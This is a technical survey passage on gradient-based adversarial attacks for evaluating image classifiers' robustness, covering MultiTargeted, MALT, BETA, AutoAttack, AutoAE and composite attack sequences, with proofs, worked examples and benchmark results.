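### How far one better loss goes

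The same study compares the repaired losses with a simple combination, the loss alternation of Antoniou and colleagues, which changes the loss partway through a run. Under plain PGD, MIFPE was stronger than the probability margin loss on 28 of the 29 models. It also came within 0.2 points of loss alternation on 28 models. So for most adversarially trained classifiers, one well-scaled loss works nearly as well as alternating between older losses.

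The exception is an ImageNet model that Xie and colleagues list as "Mixing". MIFPE left its accuracy at 62.53%, while the ordinary margin loss reduced it to 59.79%, loss alternation to 59.29% and the probability margin to 59.20%. An evaluator who relied on MIFPE alone would have overstated the model's robustness by more than three points and could not have detected the error from that result.

Such exceptions are hard to exclude because any fixed rule that weights the rivals by their current logits can favour a class that will never win, as the two artificial examples show. In the three-class case, starting from $d = 0$, MIFPE gives class 2 enough weight to move left and succeeds, while the probability margin loss follows class 1 and fails. In the case with eight rivals that can never win, the probability margin loss succeeds and MIFPE moves in the wrong direction.

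Even PMA, the strongest single attack in the study of Xie and colleagues, missed some images. On ten CIFAR-10 models, also running the most helpful second attack lowered robust accuracy by 0.05 to 0.23 points on nine of them and by 0.52 on the tenth. The gaps between the top models on a leaderboard are often just as small. Combining attacks can make a much larger difference on other models. Yu and colleagues include a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with MMA, a method that tries to maximise the distance from each image to the decision boundary. Its robust accuracy was 47.69% under cross-entropy, 48.66% under the margin loss, 47.24% under MIFPE and 47.05% under T-MIFPE, each with 100 steps. AutoAttack, which used at least 4,900 steps, lowered it to 39.76%.

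## Attacking each wrong class separately

Cross-entropy and the margin loss take their direction from the current logits, and in the three-class example that direction leads toward a class that can never have the highest logit. An attacker can avoid this by choosing one wrong class, optimizing its logit difference for a whole run, and then repeating this with the next class. Gowal and colleagues call this attack MultiTargeted. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019), by an overlapping group at DeepMind, used it the same year to test a new training method.

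### The MultiTargeted attack

MultiTargeted is ordinary PGD with a different surrogate loss at each restart:

1. **List the targets.** Take all $K-1$ wrong classes or, to save time, only the $T$ wrong classes with the highest logits.
2. **Fix a target.** Take the next class $t$ on the list and use $z_t - z_y$ as the surrogate loss.
3. **Run PGD.** Start from a random point in the allowed set and take a fixed number of steps with this loss.
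4. **Check.** Stop if the classifier gives any wrong label, whether or not it is $t$.
5. **Move on.** Otherwise restart with the next target. After the last one, begin the list again, until the restarts run out.

Gowal and colleagues replace the sign step with Adam, an optimiser that scales each entry of the gradient by its recent size. The step size starts at 0.1 and drops to 0.01 halfway through the run and to 0.001 three quarters of the way through.

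In the three-class example, the attacker chooses a number $d$ between −1 and 1, and only class 2's logit can exceed the true class's. The logit difference for class 1 is $-0.5 + 0.4d$, so a run aimed at class 1 ends at $d = 1$, where the difference is still −0.1. The difference for class 2 is $-0.8 - d$, which increases as $d$ decreases, so a run aimed at class 2 reaches $d = -1$ from any start. The difference there is +0.2, and the image is misclassified. Two runs, one for each wrong class, are therefore always enough.

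The margin loss succeeds from 39% of random starts, so its success rate is $1 - 0.61^2$, or 63%, with two restarts, and it needs ten to pass 99%. Cross-entropy reaches 92% with two restarts. MultiTargeted also succeeds on the example where cross-entropy failed because eight classes the attack could not reach outweighed the one it could. One of its nine runs targets that class alone, so the other eight classes don't affect that run's direction.

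### The guarantee for linear models

Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted always finds the best attack under three conditions:

- The logits are linear functions of the image, $z_i(x) = w_i \cdot x + b_i$.
- The allowed set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ balls are both convex.
- The attack has at least $K-1$ restarts, one for each wrong class.

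"Best" here means the largest margin anywhere in the allowed set.

The proof starts from a single logit difference, which for a linear model is also linear:

$$z_t(x) - z_y(x) = (w_t - w_y)\cdot x + b_t - b_y.$$

Its gradient is the same everywhere. On a convex set, a linear function has no local maximum below its global one, so PGD reaches the top from any starting point if it takes enough steps. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball the top is easy to write down. Every number moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its entry in $w_t - w_y$, and the difference grows by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries. (Where a pixel value would leave the range from 0 to 1, it stops at the end of the range.)

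Each run thus finds the maximum for its own target. The largest of these maxima is also the largest margin in the set, because the order of the two maximisations doesn't matter:

$$\max_{x' \in S}\;\max_{t \neq y}\,\big(z_t(x') - z_y(x')\big) \;=\; \max_{t \neq y}\;\max_{x' \in S}\,\big(z_t(x') - z_y(x')\big).$$

An attack with the margin loss works directly on the left-hand side. For a linear model, the margin loss is the maximum of $K-1$ affine functions, so its surface is shaped like a valley. Gradient ascent climbs whichever side it starts on, and the other side may be higher. Cross-entropy is smoother but also convex, and it can have several separate local maxima on the boundary of the allowed set. In the theorem, MultiTargeted is "stronger" than ordinary PGD, but "at least as strong" would be more accurate because the two often tie.

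Gowal and colleagues tested how often ordinary PGD fails on a million random linear classifiers. Each classifier took a single number as input, which the attacker could change from 0 to any value between −1 and 1. They drew the weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1 and counted only cases in which an adversarial example existed. With three classes and two restarts, ordinary PGD found one 96.16% of the time, and MultiTargeted always did.

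All the failures came from classifiers with only one wrong class that could win, where ordinary PGD succeeded 92.39% of the time. Ordinary PGD cannot fail if both wrong classes can win. Either both win at the same end of the interval, so the whole loss slopes toward that end, or they win at opposite ends, so the attack succeeds at either end. With more classes, ordinary PGD also did worse when fewer of them could win. Gowal and colleagues consider having few such classes typical of a good classifier, which may confuse a cat with a dog but never with a truck.

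### Where the guarantee ends

The proof carries over to any network that is exactly linear inside the allowed set, whatever it does elsewhere. Deep networks are at best approximately linear there. Gowal and colleagues try to extend the argument through the set of logit vectors that the attacker can reach,

$$Z(x) = \{\, z(x') : x' \in S \,\}.$$

They argue that the linear analysis applies again if $Z(x)$ is convex, but this condition is too weak. Suppose there are two classes and the input is a single number. The true class's logit is always 0, and the other logit is a function of the input with peaks of different heights. The reachable logits form a line segment, which is convex, but gradient ascent can still stop at one of the lower peaks. Because the attack searches over images rather than logits, the logit difference must have no local maxima below its global maximum when viewed as a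 function of the image.

Gowal and colleagues say that either MultiTargeted or ordinary PGD with the margin loss can be the better attack when $Z(x)$ isn't convex. They illustrate this with two-dimensional inputs, three classes and a linear classifier on a non-convex allowed set. In one example, the worst point lies in the top right corner, and PGD reaches it from a larger share of starting points than MultiTargeted does. After the input is shifted slightly, MultiTargeted does better.

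A one-dimensional example with curved logits shows how changing targets during a run can help. The true logit is again 0, and $d$ ranges from −1 to 1. Class 1's logit rises steadily from −0.5 at $d = 0$ to a peak of −0.3 at $d = 0.5$, then falls. Class 2's logit is −0.9 at $d = 0$ and has its minimum of −1 at $d = 0.2$. From that minimum, it climbs slowly to the left, reaching only −0.4 at $d = −1$, and steeply to the right, reaching +1 at $d = 1$.

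Both targeted runs from $d = 0$ fail. The run targeting class 1 ends at that class's peak, where the label is still correct, and the run targeting class 2 moves left to $d = -0.4$. The margin loss succeeds. It first moves the attack right by increasing the class 1 score. At about $d = 0.48$ the class 2 score, already rising steeply, overtakes the class 1 score, and the attack then increases the class 2 score until it succeeds at $d = 1$. Class 1 is never the predicted label, but its gradient moves the attack out of the region where the class 2 gradient points left.

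How well MultiTargeted works depends on how close the network is to linear around each image. Gowal and colleagues measured this by collecting the gradients of each logit at a hundred random points around each of ten test images. In a linear network, each logit has the same gradient at all hundred points. The gradients of three robust CIFAR-10 classifiers and a small MNIST network lay close to a few common directions. Those of two larger MNIST networks, including the robust classifier of Mądry and colleagues, varied more.

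### Results at equal budgets

Gowal and colleagues gave both attacks the same number of gradient steps. They tuned ordinary PGD for each classifier by searching over optimisers, step sizes and losses, but used fixed settings for MultiTargeted. If anything, this favours ordinary PGD. The table's last column gives the best attack by other researchers at the time. The combined attack adds one restart with the margin loss after each round of targets, which takes about 11% more computation.

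| Classifier | Limit $\varepsilon$ | Tuned PGD (%) | MultiTargeted (%) | Combined (%) | Best earlier attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 44.51 | 44.05 | 44.03 | 44.51 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 53.70 | 53.07 | 53.07 | 53.44 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 88.21 | 88.43 | 88.36 | 88.42 |

(TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness.)

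With figures of 44.03% and 53.07%, the attack ranked first on the public leaderboards for those two classifiers. These runs were very long, with up to 200,000 gradient steps per image on CIFAR-10 and 2 million on MNIST, so they compare the attacks at close to full strength.

Shorter runs show the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues tested four robust classifiers with 200 steps per run and twenty runs per target, and MultiTargeted was the stronger attack on all four. On three of them it was clearly stronger even when it targeted only the two wrong classes with the highest logits. More restarts hardly helped ordinary PGD, and one run per target succeeded on more images than hundreds of ordinary restarts. This would be expected if some images have an adversarial example that an attack using the margin loss approaches from only a tiny share of starting points.

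On MNIST, ordinary PGD was better, and a simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that only one wrong class can win. Let $p$ be the chance that a run with the margin loss heads for that class, and $q$ the chance that a run heading for it actually finds an adversarial example. With $n$ independent runs in total, the two attacks succeed with probability

$$P_{\text{margin}} = 1 - (1 - pq)^n, \qquad P_{\text{MultiTargeted}} = 1 - (1 - q)^{n/(K-1)}.$$

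Suppose there are ten classes, an attack can reach only one of the nine wrong ones, and each method gets 180 runs. Let $p$ be the chance that a margin-loss run heads for the reachable class, and $q$ the chance that a run aimed at that class succeeds. If the network is nearly linear, $q$ is close to 1, and with $p$ at 1% the margin loss succeeds 84% of the time and MultiTargeted almost always succeeds. If the network is highly nonlinear, with $q$ at 1% and $p$ at 50%, the margin loss succeeds 59% of the time and MultiTargeted only 18%, because MultiTargeted uses eight ninths of its runs on classes it cannot reach.

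Gowal and colleagues adversarially trained two further MNIST networks, and the results fit this explanation. The smaller network behaved more linearly, and at equal budgets MultiTargeted reduced its accuracy to 73.56%, compared with 74.13% for ordinary PGD. On the larger network, PGD was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 91.98%, compared with 92.96% for MultiTargeted. With nine times as many runs per target, MultiTargeted reduced the larger network's accuracy to 92.05%, close to PGD's result.

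Gowal and colleagues attacked three ImageNet classifiers with a large limit of $\varepsilon = 16/255$, using the first 1,000 test images. MultiTargeted was the stronger attack with two or more targets. Under ordinary PGD, a network with extra denoising layers looked more robust than the same network without them, but under MultiTargeted the two were about equal.

Qin and colleagues found a larger reversal on CIFAR-10. Their training method, the local linearity regulariser (LLR), penalises a network when its cross-entropy near a training image departs from a straight-line prediction. They compared it with three other methods on the same architecture:

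| Training method | Untargeted attack (%) | MultiTargeted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 55.26 | 49.79 |
| LLR | 54.95 | 52.81 |
| TRADES | 51.65 | 50.53 |
| CURE (penalises curvature) | 47.69 | 45.51 |

Adversarial training looks best under the untargeted attack, which used the margin loss, but comes third under MultiTargeted. An evaluator who saw only the left-hand column would have preferred the wrong method by three points. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from MultiTargeted's additional runs rather than the change of loss. But switching attacks lowers accuracy by 5.47 points for adversarial training and only 1.12 for TRADES, so the untargeted attack was much less reliable on some networks than on others.

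The small gap for LLR doesn't contradict the finding that MultiTargeted does best on nearly linear networks, because that finding concerns linear logits, while LLR makes the loss itself close to linear. With linear logits, the loss is still valley-shaped with several peaks, and an untargeted attack can climb the wrong side. A linear loss on a convex set has no false peaks, so an untargeted attack already does well against LLR.

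### Choosing targets among a thousand classes

Attacking every wrong class is practical on CIFAR-10, where each image has nine. On ImageNet each image has 999, so at 100 steps per class, a single image could take 99,900 gradient steps. Qin and colleagues left MultiTargeted out of their ImageNet tests because it could take several days even on 50 GPUs. The usual solution is to attack only the wrong classes with the highest logits. AutoAttack's targeted attack, for example, uses nine.

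The distance an image must move before a wrong class wins is a better measure for choosing a target than the class's logit, because it also depends on how quickly the logits change. In the three-class example, class 1 starts 0.5 behind the true class and gains 0.4 per unit of $d$, so it needs a move of 1.25, which exceeds the limit of 1. Class 2 starts 0.8 behind but gains 1 per unit, so it needs a move of only 0.8. An attacker with a single target would choose class 1 for its higher logit at the original image, and the attack would fail.

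Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank the targets in this way. For a linear classifier, a step of length $r$ can raise $z_t - z_y$ by at most $r$ times the length of its gradient, $\lVert w_t - w_y \rVert$, and does so only if it points along that gradient. The distance to the boundary with class $t$ is therefore

$$D_t = \frac{z_y(x) - z_t(x)}{\lVert \nabla z_t(x) - \nabla z_y(x) \rVert}.$$

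(The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, so there the nearest class is the one whose score is closest to zero.) For a deep network, the same formula gives an estimate based on the gradients at the original image. The name MALT stands for "mesoscopic almost linearity targeting", where "mesoscopic" refers to the typical distance between an image and its nearest adversarial example. The algorithm has four steps:

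1. Take the $c$ wrong classes with the highest logits as candidates, with $c = 100$ in the experiments.
2. Compute the gradient of each candidate's logit at the original image and the estimated distance to its boundary.
3. Sort the candidates by this distance and keep the nearest $a = 9$.
4. Run a targeted attack on each of these in turn until one succeeds. Melamed and colleagues use APGD with the targeted DLR loss and 100 iterations per class.

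The ranking takes about 100 backward passes, half as many as attacking one class. Melamed and colleagues count at most 1,900 passes through the network for the whole MALT attack, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. In timed tests, MALT was about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack breaks more images early and can skip its later stages for them.

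Most of this speed comes from running fewer attacks. AutoAttack spends 5,000 of its passes on a black-box attack, and its own targeted APGD takes 1,800 passes, slightly fewer than MALT. The ranking has to prove itself through the number of images it breaks:

| Classifier | Data set | MALT (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 59.84 | 59.90 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 58.82 | 58.88 |
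| ConvNeXt-L+ | ImageNet | 57.94 | 57.96 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet | 56.54 | 56.56 |
| ConvNeXt-B+ | ImageNet | 56.48 | 56.52 |
| WRN-28-10 (Wang) | CIFAR-100 | 38.79 | 38.83 |
| WRN-70-16 (Wang) | CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 42.67 |
| WRN-28-10 (Cui) | CIFAR-100 | 39.18 | 39.18 |
| WRN-70-16 (Gowal) | CIFAR-100 | 36.81 | 36.88 |

MALT was stronger on eight of the nine classifiers and tied on the other. Melamed and colleagues report that it broke every image that AutoAttack broke. But the gains are tiny: the ImageNet test set had 5,000 images, so 0.06 points is three images, and the five ImageNet gains add up to ten images. On CIFAR-100 the results vary at random between runs, and Melamed and colleagues took the best of five runs. To rule out luck, they counted an image as a gain only if MALT broke it by aiming at a class outside the nine highest logits.

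Ranking by logit can miss classes that work as targets. For two ImageNet photographs that AutoAttack failed to break, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits. On Swin-L, successful attacks also came from the first target more often when Melamed and colleagues ranked classes by distance instead of by logit. Because the attack stops at its first success, a good ranking can save time even when no additional images are broken.

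The distance estimate divides by the $\ell_2$ length of the gradient difference, but the experiments use an $\ell_\infty$ limit, which restricts the change to each pixel value separately. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the linear calculation would divide by the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which can change the order of the classes. Suppose two classes have equal logit gaps, and their gradient differences are (3, 0) and (2, 2). The $\ell_2$ lengths are 3 and 2.83, so the first class looks nearer. The absolute sums are 3 and 4, so the second class is nearer under an $\ell_\infty$ limit.

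The estimate also assumes that the gradients at the original image remain a good approximation throughout the attack. Melamed and colleagues tested this by moving images toward the edge of the allowed set and measuring how much the gradient changed relative to its original size. It hardly changed in random directions, but in adversarial directions the small changes at each step added up. The classifier looked less linear near one of the images that only MALT broke than near the others, and they suggest that this may be why hard images are hard to attack. If so, the estimate is least accurate on the images where a better ranking matters most.

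The MALT paper also proves that the gradient is stable for a two-layer network whose training images all lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Training never changes the weights' components perpendicular to that subspace, so these components keep their random starting values. Moving an image in those perpendicular directions barely changes the gradient if the distance is much shorter than the square root of the number of perpendicular dimensions. The theorem supports the assumption behind MALT but not its ranking of targets, because the network in the proof separates only two classes and so has a single possible target.

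Nine targets seem to be nearly enough on these classifiers. When Melamed and colleagues computed the distance for all ImageNet classes on Swin-L instead of only 100, robust accuracy stayed at 59.84%. But they still attacked only the nearest nine, so it is unknown how many images an attack on all 999 wrong classes would break.

### The Best Targeted Attack

Robey and colleagues derived almost the same attack as MultiTargeted in a different way. They proved that, for any classifier, an attacker can replace the 0-1 loss with the maximum of $z_t - z_y$ over all wrong classes and allowed images. Their algorithm, the Best Targeted Attack (BETA), therefore maximises this difference for each wrong class separately and keeps the best result.

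BETA keeps a separate perturbation for every wrong class. In the version in Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), each perturbation starts at its own random point. At every step, the algorithm uses a standard optimiser such as Adam or RMSprop to update each perturbation along the gradient of its own logit difference, then projects it back into the allowed set. After the last step, the algorithm returns the perturbation with the largest logit difference.

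Robey and colleagues illustrate how BETA differs from a cross-entropy attack using a linear classifier with three classes and two input numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The true logit is $-x_2$ and the wrong logits are $-x_1$ and $x_1$. At the original point $(0, -1)$ the logits are 1, 0 and 0, and the attacker may move the point by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 0.8. Increasing $x_2$ lowers the true logit. Moving $x_1$ in either direction raises one wrong logit and lowers the other by the same amount, so their effects cancel in the cross-entropy gradient. The cross-entropy attack therefore moves straight up to $(0, -0.2)$, where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the label is still correct. Cross-entropy is at its highest in the allowed set at this point, so a better optimiser wouldn't help. BETA targets one wrong class and moves diagonally, changing each input number by 0.57. The true logit falls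 to 0.43 and the target's rises to 0.57, so the label is wrong.

BETA and MultiTargeted use the same $K-1$ losses and differ mainly in the order in which they optimize them. MultiTargeted attacks one class after another, can repeat the list of classes with new starting points, and stops at the first wrong label. BETA attacks all the classes in parallel and compares the results at the end. This comparison is unnecessary when the aim is only to cause a misclassification, because any positive logit difference is a success. It is useful in adversarial training, where Robey and colleagues also use BETA, because training needs a single perturbed image.

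Robey and colleagues prove that the maximum, if the attacker can find it, determines whether an adversarial example exists. They present this result as more general than the theorem of Gowal and colleagues, which covers only linear functions. But Gowal and colleagues need linearity because they prove something different, that gradient steps find the maximum.

The derivation is a strong argument against cross-entropy but a weaker one against the margin loss. Since the order of the two maximisations doesn't matter, the true maximum of the margin loss equals the highest true maximum across the separate runs and is reached at the same image. A perfect optimiser could find it in a single run with the margin loss. Separate runs help only because real optimisers get stuck, as in the valley with two sides.

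BETA ran with RMSprop for 30 steps and a single restart against nine of the top CIFAR-10 classifiers on RobustBench. It left robust accuracy 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did, which means it broke 3 to 17 fewer of the 10,000 test images, but it was about five times faster on average. On a smaller network trained with ten-step PGD, ten steps of BETA reduced accuracy to 43.64%, compared with 45.91% for forty steps of PGD. However, BETA takes those ten steps for each of the nine wrong classes, so it used ninety steps in total.

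Robey and colleagues also ran targeted APGD for 30 iterations on the nine classifiers. It matched or beat BETA on all of them, by at most 0.13 points. With each class as a separate target, the choice between an ordinary optimiser and one designed for attacks made little difference on these networks. All of these tests used ten classes, whereas on ImageNet BETA as written would have to update 999 perturbations at every step, so it would need a ranking such as MALT's to be practical.

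## Running different attacks side by side

MultiTargeted runs an attack with the same kind of loss but a different target each time, and counts an image as broken if any run succeeds. An evaluator can combine results the same way for attacks that differ in other ways, such as their loss, search method or use of gradients. Only one attack has to succeed on each image, so a good collection consists of attacks that fail on different images.

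### Why complementary failures matter

Suppose three attacks on a classifier give these results on ten test images:

| Attack | Images it breaks | Robust accuracy alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50 |
| C | 7, 8 | 80 |

B is far stronger than C, but adding B to A breaks no new images, so robust accuracy stays at 40%. Adding C to A instead lowers it to 20%. Even without A, the strongest attack, B and C together lower it to 30%, which is a better estimate than A gives alone. An added attack helps only by breaking images that survived all the others, and you can't tell how many it will break from the robust accuracy it gives alone on the full test set.

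### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack is the best-known union of this kind. Croce and Hein combined two versions of their own APGD with two existing attacks that search in different ways, and fixed all the settings so that nobody has to tune them for a new classifier:

1. APGD with cross-entropy makes one untargeted run of 100 iterations.
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss makes nine runs of 100 iterations, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image.
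3. Targeted FAB, the "fast adaptive boundary" attack, also makes nine runs of 100 iterations, one per target.
4. Square Attack makes one run of up to 5,000 queries.

FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, whereas PGD fixes the size of the change and maximises a loss. The attack counts as successful if that change is within $\varepsilon$. At each step, FAB approximates the boundary between the true class and the target by a flat surface and moves the image toward it. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the logit gap and its gradient by the same factor, so the estimated distance to the surface stays the same. The targeted version needs only the gradient of one logit difference at each step, whereas the untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit, which takes too much computation with 100 or 1,000 classes.

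Square Attack is a black-box attack. It changes the colours in a square patch at a random position, checks the classifier's scores, and keeps the change if it brings the classifier closer to an error. It computes no gradients, so a defence can't stop it by distorting them.

The program first sets aside the images that the classifier already mislabels. It then runs the attacks in the order above, passing only the images that an attack fails to break on to the next one. If the classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, the order affects the running time much more than the result. In Croce and Hein's figures, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with extra unlabelled images labels 8,969 of the 10,000 test images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy leaves 6,174 of these unbroken, and targeted APGD leaves at most 5,954. The final count is 5,953, so FAB and Square Attack together break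 at most one more image, although they have to run to the end on nearly 6,000.

Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions before choosing. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted APGD with DLR was stronger than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 models, in one case by 12.48 points. Targeted FAB was stronger on 29 of 32 models. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted versions, because they had nine runs and the untargeted ones had five restarts. On MNIST, the untargeted versions usually did better, but Square Attack was stronger than either.

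### How far the published claims fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic classifiers from recent papers, 43 trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes and 6 against $\ell_2$ changes. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper on 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points on 13 classifiers and 30 points on 8. On the other, trained with the local linearity regulariser of Qin and colleagues, AutoAttack measured 52.84% robust accuracy, while the paper reported 52.81%. The paper's figure came from a much longer evaluation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

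Five of the 49 results show how differently the four attacks can behave (all figures are robust accuracies in per cent):

| Defence | APGD, CE | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled data, CIFAR-10 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
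| Replacement for softmax cross-entropy, CIFAR-10 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Training against a learned attacker, MNIST | 94.05 | 93.56 | 94.74 | 88.00 | 87.99 | 94.61 |

k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, which makes the classifier's function discontinuous and its gradients unreliable. FAB didn't break a single image there, while Square Attack brought accuracy down to 20.44%.

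The union mainly protects against choosing the wrong attack. On the 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers tested at 8/255, AutoAttack's robust accuracy is typically only 0.03 points below that of the best single attack among the four. The difference exceeds half a point on only five classifiers, each of which lost more than 20 points of its claimed robustness. But the best attack varies between classifiers, and an evaluator can't know it in advance. Across all 49 models, targeted APGD was at most 12 points worse than the best of the four, while the largest shortfall was about 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

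APGD with cross-entropy was never the single strongest attack on the deterministic models. Croce and Hein kept it partly for classifiers with random components, where it was the strongest attack in all nine evaluations they ran. This is probably because cross-entropy keeps lowering the classifier's confidence in the true class after the label has changed, so the error is more likely to persist on the next random draw. Robustness under AutoAttack was below the claimed value in all nine evaluations, by more than 10 points in seven. For these tests, APGD averaged the gradient over 20 passes at each step. For each image, Croce and Hein chose the adversarial example that fooled the classifier most often in five trials, so that lucky runs would not count as successes.

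How close these figures come to the true robustness depends on the classifier. One MNIST network in the study is certified to be robust on at least 93.32% of test images. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so it overestimated the true robustness by at most 0.64 points. The error was much larger on k-winners-take-all. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts, accuracy on a sample of 500 images fell to 8.0%, less than half of AutoAttack's figure. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it finds every adversarial example. In September 2021 they added automatic checks for classifiers on which the standard version may not be enough, according to the program's notes, copied in the software catalogue ecosyste.ms. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues still consider the contribution of each component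 insufficiently explored.

### AutoAE: choosing attacks by their gain per step

Croce and Hein chose their four attacks by judgement. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, let an algorithm choose. Their method, AutoAE, draws on the attacks in AutoAttack, and each member of the union is a pair consisting of an attack $A$ and a number of steps $t$. If $Q(E)$ is the share of images that the current union $E$ breaks, AutoAE adds the pair with the largest gain per step,

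$$\frac{Q(E \cup \{(A,t)\}) - Q(E)}{t},$$

and repeats this until no pair breaks another image or the next one would exceed the step limit.

Suppose that in the example with ten images, A takes 100 steps and B and C take 50 each. A breaks six images in 100 steps and B breaks five in 50, so AutoAE starts with B. C would then add two images in 50 steps and A only one in 100, so AutoAE adds C next. Together, B and C break seven images in 100 steps, and no other choice breaks more in that many steps. With a limit of 150 steps, however, A no longer fits, and AutoAE stops at seven images. A and C together would have broken eight in exactly 150 steps.

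The greedy choice isn't always the best one, but there is a limit to how much worse it can be. As the union grows, the number of images that a given attack would add to it never increases, because other attacks may break some of those images first. Liu and colleagues use this property to prove that AutoAE's union breaks at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, as many images as the best union from the same pool with the same number of steps. This is a weak guarantee for robustness tests, where attacks often differ by tenths of a percentage point. If the best union broke half of the images, AutoAE would be guaranteed to break only 32%.

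They also prove that the expected number of steps needed to break every image is at most four times the optimum. By their definition, this number is infinite if any image survives every attack in the pool, which is normal for a robust classifier. This guarantee is therefore meaningful only if the pool can break every image in the set.

The search takes fairly little compute because the evaluator can calculate the gain from stored results. The evaluator runs every attack in the pool once at each of a few step counts, records which images it breaks, and then compares unions by counting the images they contain. Liu and colleagues report that AutoAE needed fewer GPU hours than an earlier search method, Composite Adversarial Attacks, and found stronger attacks.

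They built two unions, one on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes and one on a classifier trained against $\ell_2$ changes, and applied them unchanged to 45 top defences on RobustBench. On 44 of them, the unions matched or beat both AutoAttack and Composite Adversarial Attacks. On 29, they reduced robust accuracy below the lowest figure known from any attack.

The same diminishing returns appear in practice. Xie and colleagues started with their own attack, PMA, and repeatedly added the most helpful remaining attack, up to a total of 17. For the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences, the full set lowered robust accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with PMA alone. They recommend a union of only two attacks, PMA and targeted APGD.

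### Composite Adversarial Attacks: feeding one attack into the next

In a union, each attack starts again from the original image or a random point near it. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) instead connects attacks in series, so each one starts from the image the previous one produced. An early attack can move the image close to the boundary, and a later one with a different loss may then push it across. If the accumulated change grows too large, the method reduces it to the allowed size between attacks. The method also keeps all the intermediate images and counts a success if any of them has a wrong label, so it is partly a union.

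Mao and colleagues search for the best sequence of attacks with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, each position can hold one of six attacks or no attack, with eight possible limits on the size of the change and eight possible step counts. That makes $7 \times 8 \times 8 = 448$ options per position and about 90 million sequences of length three. The algorithm starts with 20 random sequences and produces ten new ones in each of 40 generations by recombining and altering good ones, so it tries about 420 sequences in all. A sequence scores higher if it causes more misclassifications and lower if it uses more gradient steps. On CIFAR-10, they compute the score on 4,000 training images and keep the test set for the final evaluation.

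The genetic algorithm searched for three GPU-days and found a sequence that reduced an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 49.18%. Random search reduced it to 52.09%, but tried only 100 sequences in eight hours, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the genetic algorithm rather than the longer search. Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning each took five GPU-days and reduced accuracy to 50.02% and 51.44% respectively.

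The winning sequence runs MultiTargeted with 50 steps per target, MultiTargeted again with 25 steps per target, and then PGD on the margin loss with 125 steps. With nine targets, this adds up to $9 \times 75 + 125 = 800$ gradient steps. Mao and colleagues attribute its success to combining cross-entropy with the margin loss, but by their own definitions MultiTargeted uses logit differences, so the sequence contains no cross-entropy. It first raises the logit of each wrong class separately, relative to that of the true class, and then does the same for whichever wrong class has the highest logit at each step.

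They applied this sequence unchanged to other CIFAR-10 defences and also ran a new search on each defence. They compared both with AutoAttack and with a searched union of MultiTargeted, PGD and the margin-loss attack that also used 800 steps (robust accuracy in per cent):

| Defence | AutoAttack | Searched union | Transferred sequence | New search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 49.25 | 49.58 | 49.18 | 49.18 |
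| TRADES | 51.28 | 51.51 | 51.19 | 51.10 |
| Adversarial pre-training | 54.92 | 55.02 | 54.82 | 54.69 |
| MMA | 41.44 | 41.56 | 40.87 | 40.69 |
| JEM | 8.15 | 8.33 | 7.47 | 7.28 |
| PCL | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Semi-supervised adversarial training | 59.53 | 60.12 | 59.45 | 59.38 |

The transferred sequence is stronger than AutoAttack on all seven defences, by 0.07 to 0.68 points. It also beats the searched union by 0.20 to 0.86 points with the same amount of computation. This is evidence for connecting attacks in series, although the two attacks also differ in their components and in how they divide their steps. On two ImageNet classifiers, the transferred sequence had a larger lead over AutoAttack, 1.73 and 2.13 points, but the evaluation used only 1,000 images.

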